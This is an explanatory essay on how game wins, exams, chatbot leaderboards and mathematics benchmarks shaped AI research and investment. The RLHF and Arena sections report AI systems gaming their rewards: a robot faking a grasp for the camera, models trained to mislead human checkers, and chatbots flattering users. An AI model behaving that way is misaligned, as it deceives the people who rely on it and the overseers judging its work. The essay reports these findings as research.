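In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, told the audience before the match that both OpenAI and DeepMind had already beaten good professionals in private, but that nobody had seen it happen live. The researchers therefore knew a good deal about how strong such systems were, and the match added a public result against the best team.

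### Did the games change the research?

Hassabis had loved games and made them before he founded DeepMind, and the company had built its Atari player before Google bought it, so its founders did not take up games to please Google. Google endorsed this work by buying DeepMind, and the sale gave the company the means to continue it on a larger scale.

The Atari researchers did not invent the approach either. About 20 years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon by learning through self-play. Attempts to repeat this with chess and Go were less successful. Researchers also found that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make the estimates diverge, and most switched to simpler methods with better mathematical guarantees. Mnih and colleagues cite two decades of hardware improvements and recent progress in deep learning as reasons to try again.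 Hardware and the success of AlexNet therefore explain much of the timing. Still, the Atari paper redirected some researchers. Within nine months, the team that wrote for Robohub was trying to reproduce it.

The best evidence of redirection is OpenAI's shift towards more computing power. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas. The Dota team then found that its program kept improving as they gave it more computers. Brockman testified that the program started on 16 processor cores and that, each week, doubling the cores made it "2x better". It is unclear what "2x better" measures, but 13 doublings of 16 gives 131,072 cores, close to the number OpenAI used in 2018. By July 2017, Sutskever was writing that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow, and he wanted to expand OpenAI's 600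 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible.

This change of plan came before the match in August, so it resulted from the Dota experiments rather than the public demonstration. Dota was not the only cause, since Sutskever's memo also cited Google's use of a hundred times the usual computing power to design a network and a Facebook method for training one network on 256 graphics processors. Still, OpenAI had picked a contest that rewarded scale, and its experience with Dota strengthened the case for raising billions of dollars.

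The games did not determine what OpenAI built next. In January 2018 Brockman described self-play among competing programs as a credible path to AGI, which Dota and AlphaGo had "validated". That December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and would consider its model-free reinforcement learning complete after one last tournament. "Model-free" means that the program learns which actions work without learning to predict how the game will respond. Altman's message came four months before OpenAI beat OG, so the win cannot have caused the change. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but Nadella testified that OpenAI's work on language models was what had persuaded him and Scott.

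Researchers had their own reasons to switch from games to language models. Mallaby quotes one person who would have expected a system trained on trillions of words to be "pathetic", and who called language models "unreasonably effective" because they weren't. If they had worked that badly, OpenAI might well have kept adding computers to its game-playing projects.

### What survives in current training

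Deep Q-learning assigns a value to every possible action. That is practical for an Atari joystick with at most 18 actions, but awkward for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of words and pieces of words at every step. OpenAI trained its five-player Dota 2 system with proximal policy optimization, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the program can change in one update. OpenAI later used the same method to train language models to give answers that people preferred.

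The reward in that training came from human opinions, which are slower to collect than a game score. Training on problems with checkable answers is closer to the Atari work, since a program can calculate the reward automatically and the model can practise as often as its developers can afford. But a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing before this training starts, whereas OpenAI's Dota players began with random moves and learned only Dota.

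The idea of training a machine with rewards is much older than either laboratory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was first learning to program. He was struck by Turing's proposal for a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments.

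## Language models: a biology exam, a chatbot and a public leaderboard

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by making one prediction after another. Researchers can train one on almost any writing without labelling it, because the next word is already in the text. When OpenAI moved from games to language, it no longer had an automatic score that any investor could follow, and had to show people text instead.

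In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The announcement included a fluent news story the model had written about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI noted that this sample had taken ten tries, so readers knew it was selected, but they didn't know how bad the other nine were.

### What persuaded Microsoft in 2019

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI followed in July. *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, attributes the investment to GPT-2, according to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki. OpenAI's robots and game-playing systems had not convinced Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, but software that could generate language looked like something Microsoft could sell.

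The court papers give more prominence to Google. In an email of June 2019, published as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott admitted that he had dismissed the big laboratories while they competed over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. His engineers took about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though they had the design. Meanwhile, one measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had risen by ten percentage points. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

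Scott was comparing his own company's slow progress with a competitor's working products. Nobody had staged these for him, and they are better evidence than a sample story about unicorns. Large parts of the email are redacted, so GPT-2 may have influenced him more than the visible text suggests. In both accounts, language mattered and games did not.

Gates remained opposed. Nadella testified that Gates was "wanting us to just do our own" (GeekWire), and he has recalled Gates warning him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*).

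Microsoft's investment gave it a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected cloud revenue to far exceed the capped return on the investment if OpenAI succeeded. The investment was a gamble, but OpenAI's belief in ever larger models also made it a good customer for computing. Microsoft therefore had a reason to favour that approach to AI however the demonstrations went.

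### Copilot, and what Microsoft stopped building

In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Nadella was most excited about GitHub Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest the next lines of a program as someone typed. When Soma Somasegar, a former Microsoft executive, visited in February 2022, he had never seen Nadella so animated, according to *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy*. Nadella said that programmers testing the preview were already letting Copilot write up to 20% of their code. Because that figure came from people doing their own work, it was better evidence of the tool's value than a prepared example.

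Nadella then reportedly asked the head of Microsoft Research why the company had such a division at all, when OpenAI had managed with 250 people. A senior AI scientist told Olson that Nadella also instructed researchers to stop building large general models like OpenAI's, and some employees quit.

One unnamed scientist's account is weak evidence for such an order. But according to GeekWire's trial coverage, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. So Microsoft's support for OpenAI did redirect research, mostly inside Microsoft.

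### The biology exam

Bill Gates had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016. By June 2022 they had repeatedly shown him their latest model, which he thought was "kind of an idiot savant" with no practical use. He told them to come back when it could get a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates says he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He wanted the model to answer questions nobody had specifically trained it to answer.

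Gates expected the task to take two or three years. In a 2023 episode of his podcast, *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he told Sal Khan he had thought this would leave him free to work on HIV and malaria. But OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, contacted him in late August, and in early September they showed the model that became GPT-4 to about 30 people at his house.

The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open ones. An outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5. Then someone asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He called the demo the most stunning of his life, comparable only to the one in 1980 when he first saw a graphical user interface.

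The exam questions were much closer to a benchmark than the sentences Dostert chose for his translation program in 1954, because a skeptic picked the subject, examiners had written the questions for other purposes, and an outsider graded the answers. The question about the sick child was purely a demonstration, with one prompt and no scoring rule, but it seems to have moved the audience at least as much as the exam did.

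Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan and doctoral student Sayash Kapoor considered standardised tests the wrong benchmarks for GPT-4, according to a Bloomberg report carried by BusinessLive. They warned that a model may have been trained on the questions, or very similar ones. They noted that GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming puzzles published before its training data ended, but none of ten newer ones. They also objected that professionals don't spend their days answering exam questions, so passing an exam is weaker evidence of a machine's usefulness than of a student's.

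Khan, who runs the online teaching charity Khan Academy, saw the model at about the same time. When it answered a biology question correctly, he asked why, and it explained its answer, explained why the other options were wrong, and wrote ten more questions. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used. A language model produces explanations by predicting text, so it can explain the biology well without describing how it chose its answer. Khan was judging the model as a tutor, and this matters less for tutoring.

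### Did the exam change GPT-4?

The dates leave little room for it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Microsoft is preparing to invest $10 billion more in OpenAI |
| June 2022 | Gates sets the exam |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes its main training |
| Early September 2022 | OpenAI shows Gates the result |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces the investment |
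| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

The August date comes from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4. Training a model of that size takes months of computing and a long period of preparation, so OpenAI must have already settled on the design, and probably most of the data, when Gates set the exam late in the model's development.

OpenAI prepared for the exam in some way. Khan remembers its staff saying that they wanted the model to be "really good at AP Biology" and asking to use his organisation's question library to "either evaluate or train". Gizmodo also reports that Altman and Brockman approached him with passing exams in mind. If OpenAI trained the model on those questions, it did not fully meet the condition Gates had set. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model had no training specific to the exams it lists, which include AP Biology, but that a minority of the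 questions had appeared in the training data. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored a 4 in biology in the same tests, so GPT-4 would very likely have done well without the challenge.

The exam therefore validated work that was already under way. It may have had more influence on publicity, since OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a long list of exam results, but the company could easily have thought of publicizing exam results without Gates.

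The exam didn't start the investment either. In an April 2022 email read out at the trial, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire dates the negotiations to that summer, which is consistent with the email if the internal planning came first. Microsoft also set its own test that year. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response.

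Gates still advised Microsoft, but he had left its board in 2020 and could not have approved the money himself. Winning him over probably made the deal easier to defend, because he was the company's most famous sceptic. He later told Altman that he had been "very skeptical" and hadn't expected ChatGPT to get so good, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024).

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

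A model that only predicts text is awkward to use. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with a list of similar requests, because one such request often follows another on a web page. OpenAI fixed much of this with a method from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems for goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

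Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each of many other requests, and contractors ranked them. A separate network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a score.
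3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimization, the method OpenAI had used for Dota 2, made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about people. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then:

chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. If the contractor preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

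In the last step the language model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its imitation-trained version:

adjusted reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β set at 0.1, a score of 2 falls to 1.7.

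Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Most of the requests the models answered came from OpenAI's customers, so the comparison roughly measured how well the models did what the company was selling, and it doesn't show that the smaller model knew more.

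OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for paying customers in January 2022 and said it was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. Researchers who worried about uncontrollable machines had developed the method behind these models, and customers happened to want it. Other companies then copied the method because it scored well on preference and their chatbots were worse without it. This is one of the few cases in this history where work motivated by safety spread quickly.

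### What it did and did not make safer

InstructGPT did improve on some measures. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the request, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was no better on two tests of social bias. When someone asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so this was a predictable result of what the company rewarded.

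The later training hardly affected the model's knowledge either. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback and 74.0% after it. Without that training, Gates would have seen much the same exam score, but probably a less tactful answer about the sick child.

More fundamentally, the method rewards what people approve of, and people can be wrong. In the 2017 work, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues found something similar with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted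 its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

So the method made typical answers more useful and often less offensive, but it did not make the network easier to interpret or give anyone a way to verify that the system would stay within a specification. The reward model is itself a neural network, and its mistakes can be exploited.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used these methods, to the public on 30 November 2022. About a dozen people had built it from GPT-3.5 in a few weeks, partly because of rumours that the rival laboratory Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Managers called it a "low-key research preview", according to *Hello, ChatGPT*. The researchers accepted that it would sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, because a more cautious version refused questions it could answer correctly.

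OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and more than a million did. Accounts of the next two months differ. Olson gives 30 million registered users, while GeekWire gives 100 million users. At the end of January, Altman texted Nadella that ChatGPT was serving 6 million people a day, the most its computers could handle, with 50 million turned away.

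Unlike in a controlled demonstration, the public chose what to type into ChatGPT, and failures circulated online along with successes. But people mostly shared answers that amused or amazed them, such as a biblical-style verse about getting a peanut butter sandwich out of a video recorder, so the screenshots were poor evidence of how often ChatGPT was wrong.

Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment a week before OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT on 1 February 2023. Murati's evidence shows that both companies had that sum in mind earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot did not prompt the idea. It did remove much of the doubt about whether anyone would pay. In January, Microsoft's president sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

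ChatGPT had its strongest effect on companies that had been holding back. Google had built a similar chatbot, Meena, two years earlier and kept it private. After November 2022, Google's executives could see people turning to a competitor for information they used to find through search, and the company soon released a chatbot too. ChatGPT's influence as a demonstration is hard to separate from its merit as a product, since tens of millions of people tried it and found it useful. But it did determine the form that the large laboratories' work would take for the next few years.

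Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. By the time of the trial in May 2026, Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a rating

Once many companies had chatbots, buyers and journalists wanted to know which was best. In spring 2023 a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, opened a website called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

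The site first used the Elo system, which comes from chess. If model A has a rating of R_A and model B a rating of R_B, then:

A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K limits how far one vote can move a rating. Suppose A is rated 1200 and B 1300, and K is 10. A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If the visitor prefers A, A's rating rises by 10 × (1 − 0.36), to 1206.4, and B's falls to 1293.6. If the visitor prefers B, as expected, A loses only 3.6 points and B gains 3.6.

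Elo gives more weight to recent results, which suits chess players because their strength changes. A fixed language model doesn't improve between votes, so the organisers soon switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but fits all the votes at once.

InstructGPT's reward model also uses that formula, and a difference of 1 in its scores corresponds to about 174 rating points. A company that trains a chatbot on human comparisons is therefore training it for almost exactly the test used in the Arena.

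The site's visitors keep supplying new requests, so nobody can memorise the whole test, and developers do not choose the examples. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, who ran the site, reported that experts agreed with the visitors' votes 72–83% of the time. That is a good result for volunteers, but experts would still have cast many votes differently, and a small bias can decide a close ranking.

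### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

By early 2025 companies were quoting their Arena rank when they launched a model. That April, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, which put it second. The version on the Arena was an experimental model "optimized for conversationality", and it gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. When the organisers tested the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

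Later the same month, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test several unannounced versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. The highest rating among several versions is partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high.

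The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's votes and requests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

The organisers disputed much of this. They said that any developer could ask for private tests, that a released model's rating kept changing as new votes came in, and that the related test used an AI judge and 500 fixed requests, so the gain did not show a gain on the Arena itself. The last point is fair, and new votes do remove some of the luck from a selected score. But new votes don't correct for a company choosing the version that best suits the voters, which was the problem with Llama 4.

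Many of the authors worked at Cohere, whose own models ranked below the leaders, so they had an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't affect the count of Meta's private versions. The authors included Kapoor, who had criticised GPT-4's exam scores, and Sara Hooker, who proposed the idea of the hardware lottery.

### Do voters reward style and flattery?

Some of the best evidence on style comes from the Arena's organisers. In August 2024 they added the length and formatting of each answer to the calculation, to estimate how models would rank if all answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. The adjustment lowered the ranking of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is imperfect, since some answers are longer because they contain more of what the visitor needed, but the organisers later made it the default.

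Most of the evidence on flattery comes from elsewhere. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues found that all five commercial chatbots they studied tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In existing collections of human comparisons, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They usually preferred a correct answer to a flattering wrong one, but they chose well-written flattering answers often enough to teach a model to flatter.

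In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT using a new reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The chatbot began to praise almost anything people told it, including bad plans, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later reported in its review that trial users had liked the new version, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A measure of popularity had changed the product, and OpenAI followed the users' preference over the concerns of testers who had no score to support them.

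### Who pays for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena began as a university project and ran on grants and donations, some of them from Google's data science site Kaggle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2025 its founders turned it into a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation. Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led the round. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation.

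By then LMArena was also selling about $30 million of evaluations a year, and its customers included laboratories whose models it ranked. NIST had no such customers when it scored speech systems for DARPA. LMArena has a reason to keep its public voting honest, because a ranking that nobody trusts is worth little to a buyer. But its largest customers are also the companies best able to pay for many private tests, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in several firms on the leaderboard, including OpenAI.

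## Mathematics: famous problems and proofs checked by machine

Since late 2024 AI companies have increasingly used mathematics problems with a single correct answer to show what their models can do. Writing style doesn't affect whether an answer to such a problem is marked correct, whereas people who compare chatbots' answers sometimes prefer a wrong one because it is well written.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

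In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream. o3 is a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison took notes on the broadcast, including the scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students. o3 scored 96.7%, missing one of the 30 questions, while its predecessor o1 scored 83.3%, missing five.

OpenAI also announced a score on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI had introduced a month earlier. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems for it, in fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of them, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), an article on mathematical reasoning in language models. OpenAI said o3 could solve over 25% if it used a great deal of computing power on each question.

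OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but this became public only with the o3 launch, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November, but received permission only in time for the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

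Both organisations said a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, but it had not finished them when it published its statement, so they did not help check the December score.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got 10%, less than OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmark scores. The public version used less computing power, and the two tests may have used different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But customers couldn't buy the performance that OpenAI had announced. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch's results by September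 2025, although OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 24.83%.

A later test had much better controls. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system for research mathematicians that Epoch tested on its hardest tier of problems, which are meant to resemble short research projects. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%. It had no limit on computing, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of models tested under a fixed limit. Still, Epoch had thought that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. OpenAI had announced its 2024 score well before its customers could get the same result, but AI systems did later gain the ability it advertised.

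### The Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each, and people mark their proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its answers. A year later the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved.

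The Olympiad resembles a common task evaluation, since an independent committee chooses new problems every year. But AI companies can decide whether to announce their results, so the public may hear only about the models that did well.

### Why checkable answers suit reinforcement learning

ChatGPT's training depended on human rankings. If a problem has a known answer, an ordinary program can instead compare the model's answer with it and give a reward of 1 or 0, like the score in a game.

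Suppose a model attempts the same problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so a correct attempt scores +0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing, much like DeepMind's Atari player in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

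An OpenAI researcher credited o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. Mathematics thus helped the company build the model as well as advertise it.

Comparing final answers can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A model rewarded for that answer would use the same method on 26/63, where it gives 2/3, which is wrong. To reward good reasoning, a program has to check every step.

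### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs, along with a program that checks them. A nonprofit called the Lean FRO develops it. Here is a complete theorem and its proof:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by omega
```

"Nat" means that *a* and *b* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Any odd number can be written as 2*a* + 1, so the theorem is that two odd numbers add up to an even one. The claim comes before the symbol `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof here is a single command, `omega`, which runs a search procedure for simple arithmetic. The procedure has to produce a full chain of logical steps, and a fairly small program at the core of Lean checks each of them. If someone changed the last 1 to a 2, Lean would report an error, because the claim would be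 false. Setting *a* and *b* to 0, for example, would give 2 = 4.

Lean's core rejects an invalid proof step whether it came from a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model that often makes things up. This is why Lean works well with language models, and why the result of its check can serve as a reward in training.

But Lean checks only the statement that someone has typed. It also accepts this one:

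```
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal 0. A reader who took this for ordinary subtraction would think a computer had verified a falsehood. When a machine has checked a proof of a famous problem, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, which usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

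### What investors heard and paid

Some start-ups sell this kind of checking. Harmonic, a California company, built a system called Aristotle that writes proofs in Lean. It pitches checking as a way to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, and calls its goal "mathematical superintelligence". According to the company's announcements, investors put in $75 million in 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November, when they valued it at $1.45 billion.

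Harmonic also reported a gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad, with proofs checked by Lean. It announced the $100 million in July and the Olympiad result later that month, so those investors had committed their money before the result was public, while the November investors could take it into account.

The promise to eliminate hallucinations is sound for a question that someone has correctly stated in Lean. But most business questions are much harder to state that way. A bank might use Lean to prove that a program always rounds payments correctly, but it couldn't prove that a borrower is honest.

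Larger companies were courting investors with mathematics too. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the industry is convinced success in mathematics will persuade investors it is on the path to superintelligence, and that several companies have made the subject their top priority. He quotes the slogan of another start-up, Math Inc.: "Solve math, solve everything." In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, quoted by The Next Web, mathematicians had warned that the industry had "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products could do.

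### The Jacobian conjecture

By the summer of 2026, companies had moved from problems with known answers to unsolved ones. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a few days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia.

The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials, such as one that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial function can undo this one by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches space near each point. For the first function, it is 1 everywhere. For the function that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*², *y*), it is 2*x*, which varies from point to point. No function can undo this one, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

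According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial function can undo the original. To disprove it, the model needed only one function that met the condition but could not be undone. Howlett says the equation was short enough for a tweet. Anyone with algebra software could check it, so the audience for this demonstration didn't have to trust the company.

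### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time.

A much simpler equation shows what blowing up means. Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. At time *t* it equals 1 ÷ (1 − *t*). It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and has no finite value at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity tends to smooth out such growth, and for about 90 years nobody could show whether it always did so.

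On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, both written out and in Lean, that a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. An unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours using about 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *刚劝行业刹车自己却猛踩油门，OpenAI在急什么？* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. That averages 13 million tokens per agent.

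Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described a controversy over the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems, and Buckmaster asked whether their unpublished work had influenced OpenAI. The company denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It said it was unlikely, but could not completely rule out, that anonymised records of the two men's use of OpenAI's products had helped the model.

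In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement on a call with reporters with the Lean proofs that its rivals had published. OpenAI's Lean file removed the doubt about whether the company had a proof. But Lean cannot determine who had an idea first or what a model learned from its users, so checking the file did not settle the argument over credit.

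De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But the public can examine this result much more easily, because anyone can download OpenAI's proof and run the check again, whereas IBM took Deep Blue apart after six games.

### Were the proofs meant for investors?

On 8 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing, though it said it had not decided when to list. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. 吕 interprets the proof as a way for OpenAI to show the market what its next model could do. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further research papers. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) mocked them as "a marketing gimmick to raise hype for an IPO".

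These commentators are inferring a motive from the timing. No investor is on record as buying shares because of a theorem, and the June filing shows that OpenAI was considering a listing before it had the proof. As far as the listing is concerned, the proof could at most have certified work already under way. Howlett's report that several companies had put mathematics first, partly to impress investors, is stronger evidence that the wish to impress funders redirected research. But those companies also had a technical reason, since they could use checkable problems to train their models.

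### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

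The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they say harms mathematics. Famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses". Until now, solving one reliably meant that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians then studied the method, gave talks about it and simplified it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of ...".

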